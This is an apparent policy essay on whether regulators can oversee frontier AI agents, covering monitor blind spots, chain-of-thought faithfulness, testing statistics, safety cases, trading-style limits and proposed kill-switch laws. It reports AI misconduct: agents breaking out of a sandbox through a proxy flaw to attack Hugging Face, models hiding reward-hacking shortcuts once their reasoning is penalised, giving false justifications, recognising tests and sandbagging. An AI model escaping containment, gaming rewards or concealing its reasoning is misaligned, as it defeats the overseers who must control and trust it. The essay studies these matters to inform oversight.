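The experiments gave people time to think, which people supervising an agent often won't have. If an agent takes 5,000 actions an hour, a single reviewer has 0.72 seconds to check each one. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the company needs 42 reviewers to check everything that agent does. One reviewer could check 120 actions an hour, or 2.4% of them, and if they picked those at random, they would have a 97.6% chance of missing a single harmful action.

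One person watching all 700 of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had about five seconds an hour for each.

The AI Act specifies how many people must review a result for only one use, remote biometric identification, which includes picking faces out of camera footage. Two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For all other uses, the developer and the business using the system decide what effective oversight requires.

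Companies can have a second AI system read the logs and pass on whatever looks suspicious. If it forwards 1% of the 5,000 actions, the reviewer gets 50 an hour and has 72 seconds for each. That is feasible, and roughly what Reed and colleagues have in mind, but it depends on the monitor choosing the right 1%.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a monitor of this kind, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*. In a simulated security exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. A human reviewer who saw only flagged records would miss those violations. The institute warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which is an argument for using a monitor from another company.

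A law could instead require human approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying money, deleting records or entering a new system. If an agent asks for approval ten times an hour, the reviewer has six minutes for each request. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which actions need approval, but that takes much less foresight than predicting everything an agent might do.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

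Many models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the kind of explanation a regulator or a rejected applicant would want, and it costs little to store.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes research on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. The researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often gave false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

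In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) think people have read too much into results like these. They repeated the hint test on three small open models, and it labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. When they replaced those explanations with three dots, the model changed its answer more than 20% of the time in many of the set-ups, so the explanations had some influence on the answers even though they never mentioned the hint.

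Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts for nearly 90% of cases. They conclude that much of the apparent dishonesty is incompleteness, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. But extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in machine-readable tags or a visual marking.

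The distinction matters more to researchers than it would to the supermarket's applicant. If her postcode counted against her, an explanation that omits it is no use to her, even if the rest is accurate.

#### What happens when developers penalise the words

Regulating a model's written reasoning, for example by fining a company whenever its model admits to breaking a rule, could backfire. An accident described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows why. In a small training run, not used for any released model, the training process could penalise a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a reward without properly doing the task.

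*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Google reports that terms related to these shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone reading its reasoning would miss more of them.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty, when it was applied, probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

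Suppose a law fined the recruitment system's developer whenever the written reasoning mentioned an applicant's postcode. The developer could train the model to stop using postcodes or only to stop mentioning them, and an inspector who read only the reasoning couldn't tell which it had done. A rule that a model's output must state that it followed the law has the same defect. The penalty has to depend on the system's decisions, which an inspector can test by changing the postcode on an application and running it again.

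A better rule would protect the reasoning from this kind of pressure by requiring developers not to reward or penalize it during training, and to disclose any lapse. Google already has a policy like this. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as avoiding "training directly against our monitors" and urging the rest of the industry to preserve transparent reasoning.

Developers who intend to keep their AI systems explainable may still fail. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of one model's chains of thought to the system that assigns rewards. The same error affected two other Anthropic models and went unnoticed for a long time. If a developer can miss such an error in its own training runs, an outside regulator has little chance of finding it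 without the developer's records.

Even a perfect rule of this kind might lose its value. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research on two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what it writes. The first improves with better base models, and the second with some kinds of training. OpenAI's researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A statute that relied on today's chains of thought could be obsolete before the high-risk rules start.

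#### When an explanation makes supervision worse

In the second part of the British test of AI monitors, the share of violations the monitor missed rose from 19% to 51% when it could read the agent's full reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why or give the number of records, so this result shouldn't be given too much weight. The reasoning may have made bad actions sound sensible. But in other experiments that Exame mentions, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

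Explanations can also mislead people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The AI Act requires interpretable output partly to help people supervise the system. If a fluent explanation makes supervisors less suspicious, the duty to explain will weaken their supervision. Regulators could guard against this by having reviewers look at the evidence and record their own view before they see the system's reasons.

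### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, investigators could examine its internal workings instead. The prospects for this improved noticeably in autumn 2026.

In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much easier to interpret than most experts believed. For example, one neuron in an older image model had seemed to mix unrelated things because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which both contain.

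IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and found that about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) broadly supports this, finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

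Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and doubts that the work changes much overall. Nanda's main worry is that a list of what each neuron does is an incomplete account of what the model does, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with another one. The unexplained neurons also matter, since 2% of a million is 20,000.

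A court would need to know what caused a particular decision, not just what each neuron represents, and the other side's expert would need to be able to check the answer. Earlier interpretability methods made that check difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a signal labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. If two experts presented conflicting maps, the judge still wouldn't know what caused the decision.

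Neurons have an advantage here because they are part of the model, so both experts would be looking at the same ones. Arora and colleagues' neuron-based tracing method is a step towards explaining particular outputs, but it is still a research tool, and no regulator has a standard for when a trace is good enough to rely on. The experts also need the model's weights. Anyone can download Qwen's, but the developers of most leading American models don't release theirs.

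This evidence will probably help to accuse a company before it can help to clear one. Suppose the applicant's expert finds neurons in the recruitment system that respond to postcodes from poor districts, and the system accepts the applicant when the expert switches them off. That is strong evidence that her postcode mattered, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. To prove that postcodes played no part, the supermarket would have to rule out every way they could have influenced the result, including through neurons that nobody can explain.

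As part of a duty to explain decisions, legislators could require a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the version of the model that made each decision, with its inputs and settings, for as long as people can challenge the decision. Applicants' experts could then rerun the model with altered facts now, and examine its neurons when the methods are good enough. Neither test is possible if the company has overwritten the model with an update.

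## Can a regulator verify that an AI system is under control?

An expert who reruns a recruitment system for a rejected applicant examines one decision the system has already made. A regulator who wants to prevent harm needs some assurance about every decision a system might make, including in situations nobody has thought of. A mathematical proof could in theory provide this assurance, and testing can provide a weaker form.

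### Why no checker works on every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can correctly tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever, though the answer is obvious for many programs. Henry Rice later extended this result to any behavior that some programs have and others don't. Harming people is one such behavior, so Rice's theorem implies that no method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will harm people.

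Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reached the same conclusion by a related argument. Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine whether running any given program would hurt people. Take a program that can't hurt anyone by itself, and add a final instruction to open the gates of a dam and flood the valley below. The new program hurts people only if the original part finishes, so checking it for harm would also reveal whether the original program finishes. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, so such a checker can't exist.

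They then assumed that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program. Guaranteeing its safety would require a checker that cannot exist, so they concluded that nobody can be certain of containing it.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, pointed out that regulators and engineers need to judge only particular programs, not every possible one. A program that displays "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER conceded that a system might be predictable in principle but too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

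Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a checker might work with a small error rate. They doubt that such restrictions would suit a machine meant to solve problems like epidemics and poverty. They illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all, and when the paper came out, nobody had managed to analyse about 40 programs of one small size. Volunteers settled the question for that size in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which supports CSER's point about particular cases.

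These theorems do not rule out a checker that answers either "shown to be safe" or "not shown to be safe", so a regulator could also use one and refuse permission in the second case. The regulator would sometimes reject a harmless system, but it would not approve a dangerous one as long as the checker's proofs were sound and covered the right dangers.

### What a proof can cover today

A neural network is in one way easier to analyse than an ordinary program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a typical network does a fixed number of calculations for each input and then stops. If the input also has a fixed length, someone could in theory check every possible input. But even a 1,000-bit input, enough for about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values, too many for anyone to check.

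One proposal is to add a filter that checks each output and replaces any that breaks a rule with a harmless one. The combined system then complies with the rule even if nobody understands the model. This works well for a rule such as "the answer must be a number between 0 and 1". A filter that recognises an email that would help a fraudster is much harder to write.

The guarantee can also disappear when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent. The filter checks one output at a time, not the combined effect of a long series, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would require every agent to stop after a limited number of steps. This would make it possible to analyse the agent but wouldn't make it safe.

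Researchers can prove some properties of real neural networks, and they hold a yearly contest for the software that does this. One typical task is to prove that an image classifier won't change its answer if every pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the contest had 138 million adjustable numbers, and a model with a trillion would be about 7,000 times larger. Another task used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but its designers had to reduce them to two or three layers.

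Many of these tools also analyze a network as if it calculated exactly, but real computers round their numbers, and Ladner and colleagues had to change the contest's rules to deal with the differences. Other tools check the program as the computer runs it, including the rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts their upper limit at 64 to 512 neurons.

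Even much better tools would need a precise statement to prove. "The label stays the same when the pixels change slightly" is precise, but nobody has defined mathematically what it means for an agent to stay under its developer's control. For now, proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers have proved that an operating system does what its designers specified, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a proof that the program controlling an agent's internet access never allows a forbidden connection. OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw, and a proof can rule out such flaws in the parts it covers.

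A certificate can also go out of date. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. CSER's reply applies here too, because a developer could allow only changes that somebody has checked. But a law should still treat a certificate as covering one version of a model with one set of tools, and require a new certificate when either changes.

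### What 3,000 clean tests are worth

Regulators have to rely on tests because nobody can prove much about a frontier model. Suppose a developer gives an agent 3,000 tasks and it never leaves its permitted network. If the agent left the network on average once in every 1,000 tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without leaving (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05). The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

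If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a breakout, the results are still compatible with 1,000 breakouts in a million tasks. The upper limit on the breakout rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a breakout, which would cost $60 million at $20 each. If the agent broke out once in the 3,000 trials, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6 in 1,000.

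A test of 3,000 trials can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent's true failure rate were one in 23,500, the rate of unauthorised entry that Anthropic found in its own records, there would be an 88% chance of seeing no failures in the test.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent of one another and resemble real use. They often aren't independent, because writing new test scenarios is slow and developers run the same ones repeatedly. If the 3,000 trials are 100 runs each of 30 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would then be about 1 in 10. Failures in Anthropic's runs were clustered in this way, with four of the six affecting the same organisation.

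A random sample of tasks can also miss rare situations. The publisher's agent broke into a server because a link had expired and the server happened to have a flaw that the agent could find. If such a combination comes up once in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 97% chance of missing it.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they may fail together. An average of 1,000 failures per million tasks could mean one failure a day for nearly three years, or 1,000 in an afternoon because a news event caused errors in every copy at once. A regulator would much prefer the first case, but the average is the same in both.

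### Models that can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The cars passed honestly run tests, but the results showed very little about how much they polluted on the road. An AI model can also come to recognise a test and behave better during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

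According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In some experiments, models have also underperformed when being evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging. The studies that Uuk and colleagues graded leaned against models having situational awareness, but that is a broader ability, since a model can notice that a task looks artificial without knowing much about itself.

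Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves safely in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials then show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit. The arithmetic is the same whether the model is being deceitful or has merely learned to be cautious in tests, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is true.

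Tests can also mislead when a model does not recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe research on models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A regulator could similarly examine records of what an AI model does for real customers, while protecting their privacy. The developer usually holds these records, so the regulator needs a legal right to see them.

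### Measuring what a model could do

A developer may argue instead that its model isn't capable enough to escape, no matter how it behaves. This argument was convincing for early chatbots, but it depends on measuring a model's abilities, and METR finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

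If a law had imposed stricter duties at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this model was well below the threshold or at nearly three times the threshold. METR has since written harder tasks and will have to keep doing so. Each new set takes people time to write and check, while the models' time horizon now doubles in under four months.

### Who does the checking

Developers know their models best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. A review at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what an outsider can add. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), the company plans to strengthen its security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to review that claim.

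Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This puts Anthropic close to its own threshold, but the evidence is too uncertain to show whether it has crossed it. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included unreleased models, which an auditor limited to public products would not have seen.

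Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR on much of this. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to speed up. That is a reasonable concern, and a good argument for a public authority that can read the full evidence in confidence.

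Voluntary evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR acknowledges that developers have given it access to models and free computing credit. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that when it evaluated GPT-5, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist to be more confident that the test results weren't misleading. An outsider can hardly avoid asking such questions, because only the developer knows everything that went into training, but legislators could at least penalise false answers.

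#### Auditors who have yet to learn the job

From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the access that METR got by invitation, but it is less clear who will be competent to use it. AI auditing does not yet have an equivalent of the professional exams that financial auditors pass or the accounting rules that all companies share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists verification and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as subjects for research, so auditors will have to apply methods that scientists are still developing.

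An accountant could confirm that a developer ran 3,000 tests and reported the correct number of failures. But it takes someone who could have designed the tests to tell whether they were 30 tests repeated 100 times, or whether the model had detected that it was being tested. Many people with that expertise work for AI developers or might want jobs with them.

The state could test auditing firms before relying on them. It could give each firm a model with a planted fault, such as a tendency to conceal failed tasks, and license only the firms that find it. Passing would be some evidence of a firm's skill, but only at finding the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

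#### What the Commission's powers add

The European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint its own experts to evaluate it, so the developer doesn't set the terms of the evaluation. METR and Redwood Research were confined to 18 days of activity when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, but the Commission wouldn't be. It could also write tests that the developer has never seen and so can't have trained the model to pass.

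The Commission would still have to find experts, and there are few to choose from. METR, for example, already gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office and also evaluates models with the companies' cooperation. Legal powers don't improve the statistics either. If the Commission runs 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is the same 1 in 1,000, though the Commission has better reason to trust that the tests were fair.

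### Watching from outside

Regulators can also look for signs of trouble visible without the developer's help. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI, lists 12 kinds of evidence. Conversations that users post online after a system has behaved strangely are among the most promising. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used them to document hundreds of incidents. Investigators can also look for unexpected connections to outside computers, or a gap between what a system reports to its operators and what it has done.

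The specialists considered excessive effort especially revealing, such as when a system does far more than its task requires or uses the skills of a government hacking unit for something trivial. Breaking into a company's servers to get the answers to a test is a good example.

The paper concludes that public information alone isn't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Developers and cloud companies hold much of the best evidence in private records, and outsiders see even less when someone runs an agent on their own machines. When the paper came out in June 2026, there was no confirmed incident to apply its methods to. The breakouts that became public the following month support its conclusion. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had broken in, and the organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

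Outsiders are thus more likely to see the damage than to identify the system that caused it. A regulator could connect the two by sending the technical details of an unexplained intrusion to every frontier developer and requiring each to search its logs. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face four days after the public announcement, and only because its alarm had gone off. A compulsory search might have been quicker, and it would work even when no alarm goes off. The paper suggests similar arrangements with cloud companies, because a few of them run most of the computers that frontier models need.

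### Making the developer show that it is safe

All of these checks leave some doubt, and the law has to decide whom that doubt counts against. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Britain then began requiring the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. The installation can't operate until the regulator accepts it.

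A developer that wanted to test 1,000 hacking agents could write a safety case whose main claim is that no agent will enter an outside computer. The developer could support this by claiming that the agents have no route to the internet, that a monitor will alert staff within five minutes if an agent finds one anyway, and that staff can then stop every agent within another ten minutes. The evidence might include a proof about the software that blocks connections, a report from outside testers who tried to get out, and the results of timed drills. A regulator who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to challenge.

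This also makes "under control" specific enough to check. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering that treats control as keeping a system within stated limits. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can fail even when every part works as intended. For instance, OpenAI's leaders didn't know in July what one of their teams had seen in May. Testing the model would not have found that weakness, but a safety case should cover who passes warnings to whom. Barrett and colleagues have not yet extended their work to systems with several AI agents, and OpenAI's test involved many.

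Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the correct combined rate only if the failures are unrelated. If the network barrier fails in one test in 1,000 and the monitor misses one escape in ten, multiplying gives one unnoticed escape in 10,000 tests. But an agent clever enough to get through the barrier may be just the kind that the monitor misses. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape and the rate is still one in 1,000.

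#### Who has to prove what

California's attorney general has to prove that a developer broke the law, and the European Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can demand new safeguards under Article 93. If the law required an accepted safety case instead, the developer would have to show that its system is safe enough, and the authorities would not have to show that it is dangerous.

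The burden of proof can determine whether an agent is deployed, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the law allows at most one breakout in 10,000 tasks, and the only evidence is 3,000 clean tests. The authorities can't prove that the agent exceeds the limit, because no test produced a breakout, and the developer can't prove that it meets the limit, because the results are also compatible with a rate ten times the limit. The agent can therefore be deployed if the authorities have the burden of proof, but not if the developer does.

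There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer when the possible harm is severe or irreversible. The developer has most of the evidence and can produce more of it. A law that punishes known problems can discourage a company from looking for them, because it has less to report if it doesn't look. Requiring a safety case gives the company a reason to look, because otherwise it has less to show the regulator.

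Whether a regulator can verify control depends largely on how much proof the law requires. No developer can offer certainty, so a law that required it would in effect ban frontier models. A more workable law would require more proof for systems with more access. A model that summarises documents and has no internet access would require much less evidence than an agent with a company's passwords. A developer that couldn't predict its agent's behaviour could still satisfy the regulator by restricting the agent's access.

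Safety cases can also become paperwork exercises that don't really test whether a system is safe. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. The developer of a model with a long record of clean tests could easily make the same mistake.

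A regulator can reduce this risk by paying independent experts to argue against each safety case. It can also require the developer to list in advance the events that would show the case was wrong, and to stop work if one occurs. The list should include any unexpected internet access during a test that is supposed to be sealed. OpenAI staff saw such access in late May, more than a month before the agents entered Hugging Face.

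## Can limits and off switches work on machines that nobody fully understands?

Stock markets have relied for years on limits that work even when nobody can predict what a machine will do. Trading programs place orders faster than anyone can read them, so regulators require a separate check between the program and the exchange. The check covers simple things such as order size and the money at risk, and regulators don't require a person to follow the program's reasoning for each order.

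### Checks before every order

Investors and trading firms reach American stock exchanges through brokers. The Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, makes each broker responsible for everything that passes through its connection, including its own trades. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders that look like duplicates, and orders whose price or size is outside set limits.

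Suppose a broker sets its own limit at $50 million and already has $49.9 million at risk. Its controls block the next order, for $200,000, whether it came from a brilliant strategy, a bug or a typing error. The broker chose the limit in advance, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how.

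One of Knight's programs split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old code still worked without it.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old code, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started running the old code. With no working counter, it kept sending orders long after it had completed the customers' requests.

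In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its staff could see a large position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm. They looked for the fault while the program was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old code too.

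People had written every line of Knight's software, and an engineer could in principle have read it and found the mistake, but that didn't help that morning. An automatic limit would have helped, and the Market Access Rule already required one. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

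On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds. If the losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. A check for duplicate orders might have stopped the trading even sooner.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't look for similar problems elsewhere. An inspector could have found the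 gap by feeding dummy orders into a test copy of the program until they exceeded the limit, which would have been more useful than reading the firm's description of its controls.

Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm, to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

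### Kill functions and pauses

Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind each order. At Knight, cancelling the unexecuted orders wouldn't have been enough, because millions of others had already become trades and the servers were sending more. Staff also had to disconnect the program, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to do so.

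Exchanges can also halt all trading at once. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These halts, which happened four times in March 2020, are meant to give people time to catch up. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, the price of one heavily traded futures contract recovered after trading in it paused for five seconds.

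The evidence that trading pauses reduce harm is mixed. In a 2019 study of pauses in individual Nasdaq shares, the economists Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders work out what a share was worth. But they found no cooling-off effect, since prices became more volatile and trading became more expensive. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. China introduced market-wide pauses in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed.

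### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Trading limits work well because orders pass through a gateway, the danger is easy to measure, each order belongs to a known firm, and the losses are usually bearable. An AI agent on the open internet meets only some of these conditions, and a copied model meets almost none.

| Condition | Trading program | Agent on the open internet, run on its developer's servers | Model whose files someone has copied |
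|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | Yes, the broker | For running the model, but not for everything it does | No |
| Measurable danger | Yes, in money and orders | Partly | Only by whoever runs the copy |
| Identifiable firm | Yes | Often, if the developer searches its records | Often not |
| Bearable losses | Usually | Sometimes | Unknown |

A developer can easily cap how long an agent runs, how much it spends and how many outside computers it contacts. In a closed test, the agent should contact no outside computers, so an automatic stop at the first connection would be simple and cause few false alarms. An agent that researches holidays may need to visit 300 websites, and a cap of 300 would not limit which websites it visits or what it does there.

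Counting is also a poor measure of digital harm. A larger financial order puts more money at risk, but a small file of passwords can do more harm than a large file of photographs. A limit on traffic might have caught 700 agents converging on Hugging Face, but it would probably have missed one agent reading a few hundred rows of somebody's database.

A more serious difference is that OpenAI's agents looked for a way round a limit, which Knight's faulty servers never did. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the summer's events, places the flaw they exploited in a "package registry cache proxy", a program that fetches and stores software packages. The agents escaped through one of the few openings they were supposed to have. A limit on an AI agent therefore has to withstand attack, and the equipment that enforces it should be separate from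 anything the agent can log into or alter.

Knight could sell its unwanted shares, though at a loss, and it survived long enough to merge with another firm the following year. The owner of a stolen database has no similar way to recover, so a limit meant to prevent that kind of harm has to work before the first bad act.

Once somebody has copied a model's weights, the developer's limits and off switch no longer work on the copy. Whoever runs the copy decides what it may do, and only that person or the owner of the computers it runs on can turn it off.

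### Laws that would require an off switch

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build an off switch before they started training. In the June 2024 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses, a "full shutdown" meant halting a covered model's training, as well as shutting down the model itself and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would have had to describe in writing when they would carry one out. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train such a model.

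The words "that the developer controlled" were a practical concession. The committee assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

Even so, CSIS lists the shutdown duty among the bill's most controversial provisions and says it went well beyond anything considered in negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The state laws that followed did not include this duty.

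The idea of requiring an off switch came back in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the most expensive hosted models to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from producing output, or shut it down completely. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps if the order was proportionate, and officials would then have to verify that the company had obeyed. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of $20 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

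The bill handles purely digital harm better than SB 53 does. A covered incident includes a model that interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that nobody intended, even if no one is hurt. But these incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face happened during a structured test, and the government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain the gap.

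The power also applies only after an incident "has occurred". If the incident is a model interfering with its own shutdown, ordering the company to shut it down adds legal pressure but no new technical means of doing so. The company would need a second way to cut the electricity or the network connection, one that doesn't depend on software the model can reach.

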